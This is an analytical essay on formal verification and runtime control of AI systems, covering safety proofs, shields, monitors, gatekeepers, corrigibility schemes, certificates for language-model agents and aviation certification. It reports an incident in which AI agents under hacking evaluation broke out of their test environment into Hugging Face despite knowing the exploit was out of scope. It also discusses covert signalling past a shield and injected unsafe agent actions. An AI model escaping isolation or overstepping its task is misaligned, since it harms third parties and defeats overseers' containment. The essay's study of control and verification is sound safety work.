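Verification is close to routine for small ReLU networks with few inputs and a specification that directly limits the output. A developer with one computer can check an ACAS Xu network in minutes, though the check may well find a counterexample. It is also close to routine to verify moderately large image classifiers against small input changes, provided they were trained with verification in mind.

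Software such as kernels and compilers can be verified, but until now this has required years of expert work. The resulting guarantee is much stronger because it covers every input and an unlimited running time. Learned controllers can have equally strong guarantees, but the examples have only a few state variables and need a trained certificate and a reliable model of the machine. For image classifiers, the drawbacks of verification include lower accuracy.

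No current tool can prove that a camera system recognises every pedestrian, because nobody has precisely defined which images show one. Even where a specification exists, verification often fails for larger changes to images and for most transformers. Many of these systems are narrow in the everyday sense, and a frozen image classifier is also narrow by Gumbau Mezquita's stasis definition. His claim that narrow systems allow "tractable universal certification" therefore doesn't describe current practice. Whether engineers can certify a narrow system depends on its specification, the range of inputs, and whether its designers built it to be verified.

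## What a proof assumes about the task and the world

A proof makes people safer only if its specification captures what they mean by safety and its model matches the hardware, the sensors and the surroundings. No proof about code can establish either. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists formal specification and environment modelling among five main challenges in verifying AI. Both can be very hard for a system with one narrow task and easy for some properties of a general system.

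### Two gaps at the crossing

The turn-taking controller never shows two green lights. But if each pass through its loop takes a tenth of a second, the side light turns green a tenth of a second after the main light turns red, when a lorry that entered legally may still be in the middle of the crossing. The specification is inadequate because the controller can meet it and still let this happen. An engineer could require both lights to stay red for at least two seconds between green phases. That is enough if vehicles have 20 metres to clear and all move at 10 metres per second or more, which is a claim about traffic and not about the program.

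The model can also be wrong about the computer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. In some memory chips, for example, reading one row of cells many times in quick succession can flip bits in neighbouring rows. A flipped bit could change the side light's stored colour from red to green, and the invariant proof would not rule this out because it covers only changes that the program makes.

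One can include such errors in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* reasons, a property proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With one step per second and an ε of one in a million, this is about 92% for a day and 7% for a month. An invariant proof has no time limit, but if the model errs at a constant rate, the real-world bound weakens over time, as statistical bounds do. A guarantee can last in practice only if somebody keeps checking the model against the world. The paper therefore recommends monitoring the model's predictions during operation and having a backup system ready, because switching off the controller of a moving car is unsafe.

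### A pedestrian detector and a collision rule

A pedestrian detector's one task is to mark the people in a camera image. Specifying this task formally means stating which images contain pedestrians, and where. *CAMUS* (2019) points out that anyone who could extract this information from an image without mistakes would already have solved the original problem. The permitted inputs are just as hard to define, because every grid of pixel values is technically an image but few show anything.

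*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers a logical rule that defines a pedestrian in terms of legs, a torso, arms and a head. The rule does not solve the problem of specifying a pedestrian, because nobody can specify those four concepts either.

*CAMUS* proposes using a simulator that draws each image from a list of settings, including where the pedestrians stand. The right answer is then known, and a verifier can treat the simulator and the detector as a single function, as in the taxiway example. But "pedestrian" means whatever the simulator draws. If it never draws a person carrying a large box, the proof does not cover such a person.

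*VERIFAI* (2019) specifies the behavior of the whole vehicle rather than the detector. At this level, people and cars can be objects with positions and speeds, so "the moving car never touches a pedestrian" is a precise statement. One can prove a simple rule of this kind by hand.

Suppose a car moving at speed v checks the distance d to the nearest pedestrian every ρ seconds. Its brakes reduce its speed by at least b metres per second each second, and no pedestrian moves faster than u. The car may keep its speed until the next check only if

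$$d\;\ge\; v\rho+\frac{v^2}{2b}+u\Big(\rho+\frac{v}{b}\Big).$$

Otherwise it brakes until it stops. The three terms are the distance the car covers before the next check, its braking distance, and the distance a pedestrian could cover before the car stops. For a car at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) with ρ = 0.5, b = 6 and u = 2, the rule requires 32.25 metres.

The invariant is that braking immediately would be enough:

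$$d\;\ge\;\frac{v^2}{2b}+\frac{uv}{b}.$$

The invariant holds while the car is parked. If the car keeps its speed, the gap shrinks by at most (v + u)ρ before the next check, and the rule's margin includes exactly that distance. If the car brakes, the gap it needs shrinks at least as fast as the actual gap. The car may speed up only if it passes the same test at the higher speed. By induction, the car never reaches a pedestrian while it is moving.

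The proof is short, but each symbol in it depends on an assumption. On ice, b might be 1 instead of 6, and the car would need 151 metres to stop. If it relied on the dry-road figure, it would still be moving at more than 12 metres per second when it reached a person standing 32.25 metres ahead.

The limit on pedestrians' speed causes the opposite problem, because they can still move in any direction. A car passing two metres from someone on the pavement could go no faster than about 1.1 metres per second, which is slower than most people walk. To make the car useful, its designers have to assume that people on the pavement usually stay there. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests modelling people as a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them. Including more behaviours strengthens the guarantee but makes the car less useful.

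The distance d is the hardest case. The rule refers to the true distance to the nearest pedestrian, but the car has only its detector's estimate. The proof therefore assumes that the detector finds everyone close enough to matter and never overstates a distance. Specifying the whole vehicle moves the undefined concept from the specification to the assumptions.

This is still progress, because engineers can often replace "pedestrian" with "solid object", which a laser scanner can locate without recognising what it is. They can also combine sensors. If each of two sensors misses an object at most once in a thousand cases and their failures are independent, both miss it at most once in a million cases. Independence is another assumption about the world, and it can be false, since fog can impair a camera and a laser scanner at the same time.

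### Machines that refuse to act without a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend proofs from software to physical machines. Their "provably compliant hardware" would operate only after checking that a formal condition holds, such as a valid digital signature or a correct safety proof. In one of their examples, terrorists use AI to design and release a virus. To prevent this, the design software, the chips running it, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each need a proof of safety before they could work. Tegmark and Omohundro would secure nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, then the chips that run advanced AI.

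Tegmark and Omohundro call provable safety the only path to guaranteed control, because even a superintelligent system cannot do what is provably impossible. They also appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. From this and the fact that computers have finitely many states, they infer that a safety property without a proof can be violated, and that a capable AI may find out how. This is correct in principle for a finite machine, but the argument covers only violations that can occur in the formal description of the machine, which may leave out events such as a flipped memory bit.

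How much of the world a proof has to model varies greatly among the examples in the two papers:

| Example | Source | What the proof would have to assume or model |
|---|---|---|
| Computer that nobody can enter without valid credentials | Tegmark and Omohundro | Working hardware; credentials in the right hands |
| Translation of a program from C to Rust | *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* | Permitted inputs and an attacker's powers |
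| AI chip that stops without a steady supply of digital tokens | Tegmark and Omohundro | Resistance to tampering; control over the tokens |
| AI that runs only until a set date or in a set area | Tegmark and Omohundro | A reliable clock or location sensor |
| DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens | *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* | An adequate list of pathogens |
| DNA screening for any possible harm | *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* | How molecular structure causes disease |
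| Self-driving car | *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* | Road users, weather and sensors |
| Medical diagnosis | *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* | The human body and its surroundings |

The first five largely avoid modelling the open world because their specifications concern what crosses the system's own boundary. A proof about the login can cover every message an outsider might send, so it does not need to predict which ones will arrive. This approach can prove that a system is protected from others, but not that it is harmless to them. Proving that a database resists attack requires a model of that database, while proving that an AI agent will never damage any database on the internet would require models of them all, including their undiscovered faults.

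Specifications of this kind are easier to provably meet because they cover less than people care about. Tegmark and Omohundro report that the code preventing an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was "00000000" for 15 years. A lock that provably rejected every other code would still have met its specification. A synthesiser could provably make only DNA sequences that a regulator has signed, but the proof would not show that the regulator had judged them correctly.

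### Objections from engineering practice

Critics of these proposals object that proofs apply to symbols, not to physical outcomes. Manufacturers would pay a great deal for a proof that a drone cannot crash, but none sells a drone with such a proof. A Mars lander with verified landing software can still be lost because a transistor fails. Defenders reply that engineers already rely on imperfect models. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* reports that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

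However, the builders wanted these bridges to stand. Someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could search for a design that follows every rule but exploits something the rules leave out. Tegmark and Omohundro want protection against a superintelligent adversary, so the record of bridges is much weaker evidence than they need.

Another objection is that the most serious threats are too complex to model. Predicting what an unfamiliar virus does to a person seems to require simulating the body, and in 2022 researchers could simulate about 20 minutes in the life of one of the simplest known cells. Defenders answer that a proof does not have to simulate anything. Conservation of energy limits how high a pendulum can swing, without any calculation of its path, and the collision rule works in a similar way. But such a proof needs a simple quantity that determines the answer, and nobody knows of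 one for whether a molecule is toxic or a message is misleading.

A model also needs data about the present state of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that perfect knowledge of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that researchers must infer from observations. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's separate worry that the next revision of physics could make a safety proof irrelevant. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that current theories are accurate under ordinary conditions, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about physical laws, but the model would still need observations of the world.

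Critics accept that AI will help to find proofs but doubt that it will help as much with models and specifications. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests that AI could propose specifications, criticise them and find cases in which two candidates disagree. In the crossing example, AI might have found the lorry. People would still have to decide which candidate is right. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan requires a system that can rewrite its own knowledge as ordinary code. They acknowledge that such a system might already have to be a general AI, which some researchers think would be too late. As an alternative, they suggest having a second AI extract the knowledge.

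Anyone can check a proof about a chip, but checking that a physical chip matches the one in the proof is much harder. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack that hides a back door in a chip's circuitry during manufacture. They propose protected factories, sensors that erase cryptographic keys when they detect tampering, and hardware designed for easy inspection, but they list these as research problems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests that proofs could let rival parties cooperate with minimal trust, and compares this to the verification of nuclear treaties. Those treaties rely on site inspections, so the comparison also supports the critics.

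These objections are strong against guarantees about outcomes, such as a guarantee that an AI will never help create a weapon. They are weaker against guarantees about the login or the token-dependent chip, where the main uncertainty is the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves recommend starting with properties that are easy to specify, without waiting for a definition of "Don't harm humans".

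### Why open-ended use resists specification

Gerrit Großmann makes a similar distinction in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. He grants that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified aims under restricted conditions, for instance by limiting an agent to approved actions, but denies that they can guarantee alignment in open-ended use. In his view, the guarantees in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* depend on an accurate world model, which is a strong assumption.

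His case rests partly on the computational hardness discussed earlier, but the specification problems would remain with unlimited computing power. People disagree about what an AI system should aim for. Even if they agreed, designers would still have to find out what people want and what each action will lead to. What people want also changes, sometimes because of the AI systems they use.

In one of his examples, an AI helps a drug company improve the way a protein binds to its target. The help looks harmless, but later a pathogen appears that relies on a closely related kind of binding, and the help becomes potentially dangerous. Nobody could have written a specification that accounted for this, because the output's safety depends on a pathogen that had not yet appeared.

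Großmann also argues that guarantees for individual systems do not add up to a guarantee for society. He cites research on software that sends police to areas with more recorded crime. Officers record more crime where they patrol, so the software sends even more officers there. This can happen even if every record is accurate, and a proof that the software allocates patrols in proportion to recorded crime would remain valid throughout.

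His claim that alignment does not compose is too broad if it includes formal guarantees. Two traffic programs that are safe only when run separately can become safe together if an engineer adds a coordinating rule and proves the combination correct. For a society of people and AI systems, nobody has a model in which to state such a proof.

### Narrowing the property instead of the system

A designer who cannot specify "harmless" can try to guarantee a narrower property of a general system. One candidate is *corrigibility*, which means that the system lets people correct it or switch it off. Specifying that the system stops when an authorised person presses a particular button, for example, does not require a definition of harm.

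*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* discusses cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which treats the person and the AI as players in a game with a shared reward. Only the person knows the reward, so the AI has to learn it from what the person does. A guarantee based on this approach depends on a model of how people's behaviour reflects their wishes.

Aran Nayebi proposed a more explicit construction in 2025. His agent has separate scores for deferring to people, keeping the off switch available, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects and doing its task. It adds them up using weights so far apart that no gain on a lower priority can make up for a loss on a higher one. If the task is worth at most 1 point and deference is worth 10, ignoring a command to stop loses 10 points and gains at most 1, so an agent that maximises the total will stop. Nayebi also gives an upper bound on the probability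 of a violation when the agent has learned its scores with small errors and plans slightly less than optimally.

The guarantee assumes that the agent chooses its actions by maximising this total, which is not how developers build today's language models. It also assumes that the learned scores stay accurate in the situations that matter, including unfamiliar ones. "Deferring" and "telling the truth" are hard to define for the same reason as "pedestrian". Nayebi shows that if an attacker can change the agent's program, no algorithm can always determine whether the altered agent will ever violate corrigibility, though it is still possible to check a limited period.

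Narrowing the property therefore helps most when the property refers to a physical button or a data connection, and less when it refers to a concept the agent has to learn.

### When isolation fails

Isolation looks like an ideal property of this kind. "The agent can exchange data only with its test environment" is easy to state and doesn't refer to what the agent wants or knows. If it is true, a developer can test a dangerous system without modelling the rest of the internet.

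In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating for their hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation the same month. Großmann reports that METR classed the case as misalignment, and that agents recognised that the attack was unintended but took part anyway. One noted that the exploit was outside the intended scope, but that its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

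The incident shows that a developer can believe in a boundary that does not exist, not that engineers cannot prove isolation. Any theorem that assumes the agent can reach nothing outside its test environment would have remained valid that month, but it would not have protected Hugging Face, because its assumption was false. Engineers should therefore prove isolation for the actual network and equipment before other proofs rely on it, and keep monitoring it afterward.

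### Is ease of specification a better dividing line?

In several cases, ease of specification is a better guide than narrowness to whether a system can carry a formal guarantee. A pedestrian detector is narrow, but nobody can specify it completely. The CompCert compiler accepts programs for almost any purpose, but its specification is precise because it covers only whether the translation preserves their meaning. A general AI system on a token-dependent chip could have a guaranteed shutdown even if nobody understood its reasoning.

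But a clear specification is not enough. The traffic controller that tests Goldbach's conjecture has a one-line specification that nobody can prove it meets. The road-sign classifiers had precise robustness specifications but violated most of them. The agents in July were not isolated, even though isolation is also easy to specify.

Ease of specification also varies between properties of the same system. An engineer can prove that a car's brakes engage whenever the measured distance is too short, but not that its camera recognises every pedestrian. Whether the car is narrow does not distinguish these two claims, so it is more useful to ask whether a property refers only to things the system can measure or control, and whether anyone can check the remaining assumptions while the system is in use.

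## General systems inside verified limits

If a safety property refers only to things a machine can measure and control, a small separate component may be able to enforce it. Engineers can then prove that component correct and leave the system it constrains unverified, however general that system is. One such component, called a *shield*, checks each action before it takes effect and replaces any that could lead to a violation. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea in 2018 to systems that learn by trial and error, whose behaviour is hard to predict while they learn.

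### A robot on a grid

The robot in this example can stay in its cell or move one cell up, down, left or right. A move off the grid leaves it where it is. In cells B2 and C2, a conveyor belt carries the robot one cell to the right at every step, whatever action it selects. The specification requires that the robot never enter the pit at D2.

```
        A     B     C     D
  1     .     .     .     .
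  2     .     >     >    pit
  3     .     .     .     .
```

Before the robot starts, a program calculates the *safe set*, the cells from which the robot can avoid the pit forever. The program begins with the 11 cells other than the pit and repeatedly removes any cell from which every action leads out of the set. It removes C2, because the belt leads from there to the pit, and then B2, because the belt leads from there to C2. In each of the other nine cells the robot can stay where it is, so the calculation ends.

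While the robot operates, the shield repeats four steps:

1. It reads which cell the robot is in.
2. It takes the action that the inner system proposes, or "stay" if no proposal arrives before a deadline.
3. It looks up the cell to which this action leads, and checks whether that cell is in the safe set.
4. If it is, the shield sends the action to the motors. If not, it sends a replacement that leads to a safe cell, which here can always be "stay".

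| Robot's cell | Proposed action | Would lead to | In the safe set? | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3 | Up | A2 | Yes | Up |
| A2 | Right | B2 | No | Stay |
| A2 | Up | A1 | Yes | Up |
| A1 | Right | B1 | Yes | Right |
| B1 | Down | B2 | No | Stay |

A simpler filter that blocked only moves into the pit would allow the last proposal, since B2 is not the pit. Two steps later the robot would be in the pit, and no filter could prevent this once the robot was on the belt.

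### Why the inner system does not matter

Let S be the safe set, and let f(s, a) be the cell that the robot reaches from cell s by action a. Every cell in S has at least one action that leads to a cell in S, and the shield uses such an action whenever it rejects a proposal. Therefore

$$s\in S\;\Rightarrow\; f\big(s,\mathrm{shield}(s,a)\big)\in S\qquad\text{for every proposed action } a.$$

If the robot starts in S, "the robot is in S" is an invariant. The proof covers every possible proposal, so it holds however the inner system produces them. The inner system could be a language model, a program that can carry out any computation, or a person trying to make the robot fall in. It could also keep rewriting itself forever. The halting problem doesn't affect the guarantee either, because the shield stops waiting for a proposal at the deadline.

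The proof assumes that the position sensor and the belt work as the model describes, that the inner system cannot change the shield's code or its table, and that the inner system has no other route to the motors. In the Hugging Face incident, an assumption of this last kind was false.

The shield on the grid restricts the inner system's movements but not its modifications. It keeps the system out of three cells without limiting how good the system can become at planning routes. It therefore differs from the short, fixed list of permitted modifications to which Gumbau Mezquita likens a shield, which would limit self-improvement.

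Listing every state works only for small worlds. In larger ones, designers can describe the safe set with a formula. The braking rule in the previous section can serve as this type of shield. The car brakes unless the distance to the nearest pedestrian passes the test, whatever the driving software outputs.

### Filters on single outputs

Melo and colleagues propose a similar device for any model that always halts. Their filter passes each output to the judge, a program that they assume can distinguish acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones. If the judge rejects an output, the filter returns a stock output that the judge accepts. The filter therefore returns only accepted outputs, whatever the model computes. Running the judge once for each output also takes far less computation than testing every possible input in advance. However, the filter increases running time, and it lowers accuracy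 whenever a stock output replaces a useful one.

Melo and colleagues give the example of a network that estimates how likely an image is to show a cat. Its raw output could be any number, so a last step forces it into the range from 0 to 1. This guarantees that the output is a valid probability, but the network may still give an image of a dog 0.99. They say the main difficulty in practice is defining the judge. They also note that the same method can produce a provably misaligned system, since it can alter outputs toward misalignment as well as it can toward alignment.

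The guarantee can fail when an agent program calls the model in a loop, because the judge assesses one output at a time. A series of outputs can be harmful even if each passes on its own, just as the move from B1 to B2 passes a filter that checks only for the pit. Melo and colleagues also assume that every input has at least one acceptable output, but on the belt some inputs have none. A judge for an agent therefore needs something like the safe set to reject any output after which harm would be unavoidable.

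### Handing over to a backup controller

Replacing a single action is often not enough. A moving car, for example, needs several seconds to stop. *Runtime assurance* instead replaces the whole controller for a time. The best-known design is the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. An advanced, unverified controller normally runs the machine. A simple, verified controller stands by, and a monitor switches to it while it can still keep the machine safe.

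Suppose that an advanced controller fills a tank that holds 100 litres. Water enters at up to 5 litres per second, and the monitor checks the level every 2 seconds. The backup controller closes a valve, which takes 3 seconds. Up to 15 litres can enter while the valve closes, so the backup can be sure of preventing an overflow only if it starts at 85 litres or less. Another 10 litres can enter between two checks, so the monitor has to switch whenever it finds more than

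$$100-5\times 3-5\times 2=75\ \text{litres}.$$

The invariant is that the level never exceeds 85 litres while the advanced controller is in control. If the level is 75 litres or less at one check, it will be at most 85 at the next. The proof uses no facts about the advanced controller.

The drawback of this restriction is that the advanced controller loses control whenever a check finds the top quarter of the tank in use, even if it would have stopped the water in time. A faster monitor and valve can let the controller use more of the tank. If the monitor checks every half second and the valve closes in one second, the threshold rises to 92.5 litres.

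The fallback must also be safe. If the tank supplies a boiler that must not run dry, closing the valve to prevent an overflow will eventually cause the boiler to run dry. The fallback then has to keep the level between two limits, which takes more work to prove. Some systems have no obvious fallback. A chatbot's refusal to answer could be as harmful as a wrong answer to somebody who asks how to treat a severe allergic reaction.

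Checking also takes time, and Gumbau Mezquita points out that a system will act unchecked during that time unless it waits for the verifier to finish. The shield on the grid makes the system wait, whereas the tank's monitor has a threshold that allows for the 10 litres that can enter in the meantime. A proof can therefore allow for a delay of known length if the designers can bound what the system can do during it.

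### Gatekeepers and the Safeguarded AI programme

Shields and monitors check a system while it runs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes how designers could do more of the checking beforehand, using its world model, specification and verifier. For example, a general AI could design a controller for a power grid and write a proof that the controller meets the specification in the world model. A *gatekeeper* would check the proof and let the controller run only if the proof is valid. This resembles proof-carrying code, except that the proof relies on a model of the world instead of axioms about a processor. Nobody would need to verify the general AI, because it would not operate the grid.

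Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this idea since mid-2024, at first under David Dalrymple, the paper's lead author. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* project descriptions define a proof certificate as an efficiently checkable argument that a controller, combined with a world model, satisfies its specification. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann gives the example of a specification that sets an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. She also describes systems that combine a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, where the certificate covers the behaviour of the whole system.

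The programme has £59 million and should end in late 2027, but its aims have changed. Its original aims were to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. ARIA offered £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning, then cancelled that part of the programme. In an interview that ARIA (2025) published in November, the programme's director at the time said that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. He expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon without ARIA's help.

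Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not be made openly available. This is a serious problem for the original plan because a gatekeeper offers little protection from people who can use an equally capable AI without one.

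ARIA moved the £18 million to tools that help AI agents write and check proofs, and shifted its applications towards cybersecurity. Eight projects with £22 million in funding will test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. Their targets range from the containment of AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy networks, though the first-round projects continue. One first-round team has interviewed more than 80 specialists in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the chains.

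ARIA wrote that success would depend on showing that its gatekeeper "actually works in a safety-critical domain". Neither Ammann's thesis nor ARIA's programme page reports such a demonstration. The closest evidence Ammann cites is HACMS, an earlier American military research programme. In HACMS, verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks on real vehicles, including a helicopter. This supports the idea of verified outer parts, but the vehicles had no general AI inside.

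### Certificates for language-model agents

Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, tested a verified gate around a language model. The model can only propose actions, such as deleting a file. Before carrying out each action, a small program written in Lean checks a *precondition*, for instance that the user owns the file and that it is in a permitted folder. Afterwards the program checks a *postcondition* on the result. A Lean proof shows that every step in an approved sequence meets its conditions. Koomullil stresses that the proof does not show that the conditions people chose are adequate.

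The test used GPT-5 as the agent, with nine file-handling tools and five tasks. Koomullil had planned to hide malicious instructions in the text the agent read, but GPT-5 refused to follow them more than 95% of the time, so he inserted 18 unsafe actions directly into the agent's proposals.

| Protection | Unsafe actions blocked |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 18 |
| List of forbidden patterns | 5 of 18 (28%) |
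| Lean-checked conditions | 12 of 18 (67%) |

None of the three set-ups blocked any of six legitimate deletions or similar actions, but the Lean-checked gate fell well short of Koomullil's 95% target. Five of the six actions it missed were deletions within a permitted total of five, and the gate blocked the sixth deletion. The other was moving a recently changed file, which the gate allowed because the rule for moving files had no condition on age. Koomullil also reports a success rate of 12 out of 13 against attacks on the declared rules, but the 13 include the moved file, which violated no rule that applied to it. The gate enforced every rule it had, and all six failures were due to gaps in the rules. The sample is small and Koomullil chose the attacks by hand, so the percentages are weak evidence of how such a gate would perform elsewhere.

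His other certificates rely more heavily on machine learning. One blocks an answer if the retrieved documents contradict too much of it. In a test with questions from a public benchmark, it caught every contradiction Koomullil inserted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of sound answers. But other AI components split each answer into claims and decide which claims the documents contradict, and the Lean proof does not check their decisions.

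Another certificate concerns *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent texts in a search system. The theorem behind it is valid, but it applies to a text only if changes of meaning move the text's embedding further than harmless rewordings do. Koomullil tested two embedding models and found that 98–100% of long paragraphs met this condition, but only 20–30% of short questions did.

### Broad capability from bounded services

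K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a way to obtain broad capabilities without a single general agent. Many AI services would each do a bounded task, such as translating a text, designing a machine part or testing a design, with limited time and resources. Together they could cover as wide a range of work as a general agent. Some services would help people develop new ones, so the collection could improve rapidly even though no service rewrites itself.

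Each released service would be narrow by Gumbau Mezquita's stasis definition, but the collection would not be, because its behaviour would keep changing. Proofs about the individual services are therefore not enough for a lasting guarantee about the collection, which needs an invariant that still holds after each new service is added.

Guarantees about parts combine into a guarantee about the whole if each part's assumptions follow from what the other parts guarantee. Computer scientists call this *assume-guarantee reasoning*. For example, a design service might guarantee that a beam will carry ten tonnes if the steel has a certain strength, and a purchasing service might guarantee steel of that strength. This can work even when two services depend on each other. Suppose both start safely, and each is guaranteed to act safely at every step if both acted safely at the step before. Then, by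 induction, both remain safe.

Without such a match, every part can meet its specification while the whole does harm. Koomullil's gate allowed five deletions per run, so ten agents under the same rule could delete fifty files. Limiting the total requires a counter that all the agents share. Similarly, a service that can read medical records but not send messages could leak them by passing text to a service that can send messages but not read records. Preventing this requires a rule about the connection between the two services.

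Some guarantees also weaken as the chain grows longer. Koomullil gives a formula for a series of processing stages. Let stage i tolerate a change of up to mᵢ in its input, and let it magnify any change by a factor of at most gᵢ. The whole series then tolerates an initial change of up to

$$B=\min_i\frac{m_i}{g_1g_2\cdots g_{i-1}}.$$

If every stage tolerates a change of 1 and doubles whatever it receives, a series of ten stages tolerates an initial change of only 1/512. Lean has checked Koomullil's proof for two stages, and he outlines the extension to longer series. A bound that shrinks this quickly would be useless for thousands of connected services. A shield that all their actions must pass through does not weaken in this way, because its proof does not depend on what happens inside the services.

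### What a shield cannot observe

Gumbau Mezquita warns that a verifier that examines only a fixed set of inputs cannot detect a modification that affects other inputs, and calls this the "Paradox of Weakness". A shield avoids this problem because it checks every action when it occurs, but it misses effects that its sensors and rules leave out. The shield on the grid covers only the robot's position, so it would allow the robot to drop its load on somebody's foot or to use its sequence of permitted moves to spell out a message to an observer.

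Designers can add sensors and rules, but wider coverage can make the system less useful. To guarantee that the robot's moves carry no message from the inner system, the shield would have to choose every move without regard to that system's proposals. This would contain the inner system completely, but the system would then have no effect on the robot. Nobody knows how to write a rule against an effect such as misleading somebody.

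### Must a supervisor be as general as the system it supervises?

Another AI could look for the harms that a simple shield misses. But that AI might also be unsafe, so it would need its own supervisor. Melo and colleagues describe a similar regress for finite machines, in which exhaustively checking a computer takes a much bigger computer, and checking that one takes an even bigger one.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that the regress never ends. To verify everything a Turing-complete system does, a supervisor must be able to represent all of its behaviour, and must therefore be Turing-complete itself. His Theorem 8 considers a tower of Turing-complete supervisors that all modify themselves in the disruptive way his earlier theorem requires. Nothing supervises the highest one, so every certificate the tower issues depends on an uncertified system. He applies this to *scalable oversight*, a group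 of proposals for supervising AI systems more capable than their overseers. In one of them, *debate*, AI systems argue against each other before a judge. In his view, any overseer strong enough to detect violations is too strong to be certified.

The shield on the grid is a counterexample to the premise. It has to represent the consequences of the robot's moves, not the computation behind them. With 12 cells and five actions, its table has 60 entries, all of which a person can check by hand. This ends the regress, even if the inner system is Turing-complete. Gumbau Mezquita himself describes such a supervisor when he discusses proof-carrying code, where the AGI has to supply a proof and the verifier "remains fast and tractable".

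He argues only that supervisors must be Turing-complete, but the theorem also assumes that they modify themselves. An interpreter for an ordinary programming language can run any program without changing its own code. Theorem 8 does not apply to a supervisor with fixed code, and someone may be able to prove a particular one correct.

The premise is more plausible when supervision requires judgement. To find a trap hidden in a long contract, a supervisor may need to understand contracts almost as well as the system that wrote it. Such a supervisor would be general in the everyday sense, even if its weights were frozen. People could not prove it correct either, but the obstacle would be the lack of a precise definition of a misleading contract, which further supervisors would also lack. Gumbau Mezquita grants that extra layers of supervision can make an undetected failure harder to achieve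 in practice. Experiments would have to measure how much harder, which depends on whether the supervisors tend to miss the same things.

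## How certification bodies treat fixed, adaptive and general systems

Authorities already have to decide which AI systems may advise pilots, read medical scans or rank job applicants. None of the rules they apply requires a formal proof that a learned model is safe. Aviation authorities have so far planned to approve only models that stay fixed in service. American medical regulators can approve certain changes to a model in advance, and EU requirements depend mainly on what a system is for.

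### Aviation starts with fixed models

Aviation standards for ordinary software assume that engineers can trace each piece of code to a requirement and test it. Since 2011, DO-333, a supplement to the main software standard, has let developers replace some tests with formal proofs, but doesn't require them to.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer argue in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that trained networks don't fit this scheme. Nobody can link an individual weight to a requirement. Structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercise, also loses its meaning, because every input activates all the neurons to some degree and a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

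The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responded with *learning assurance*, which its March 2024 concept paper defines as the planned actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. Developers describe the conditions in which the model has to work, called its *operational design domain*, and show that their data represent those conditions. They also have to put numerical bounds on the model's performance on unseen data. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect the evidence for these bounds to combine extensive testing with theoretical analysis.

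Aviation components are rated by how much harm a failure could do, from A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous) and C (major) to D (minor). EASA said it would initially accept only levels C and D for models trained on labelled examples, and only D for models trained on unlabelled data.

These first approvals exclude systems that learn in operation. EASA's guidance separates training a model on the ground from running the fixed model on the aircraft. A manufacturer that later changes the hardware or software running the model must work out which evidence to renew. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI and will start with learned models that are not updated after deployment.

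In June, EASA (2026) released for comment a draft that adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. A model can do this in a simulator and then stay fixed, so the addition does not by itself permit learning in flight.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA is exploring formal methods for neural networks, among other techniques, as acceptable evidence. The essay *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), which describes the June draft, says EASA concedes that nobody can exhaustively verify a learning system and aims to bound and manage the uncertainty instead. This aim is sensible, but proofs like those for the ACAS Xu networks could still supply part of the evidence.

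EASA's approach to AI tools comes closer to proof-carrying code. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that a tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. An AI system that writes flight software could then remain unverified if an adequate check covers everything it writes.

### The joint standard and the first products

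Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing a common standard for machine learning in aviation, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025, they aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B.

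Under the standard, engineers first define, train and verify the model, then install it on the aircraft's hardware and check that it still performs as well. This second check matters because the aircraft's computer may round numbers differently from the computer that trained the model.

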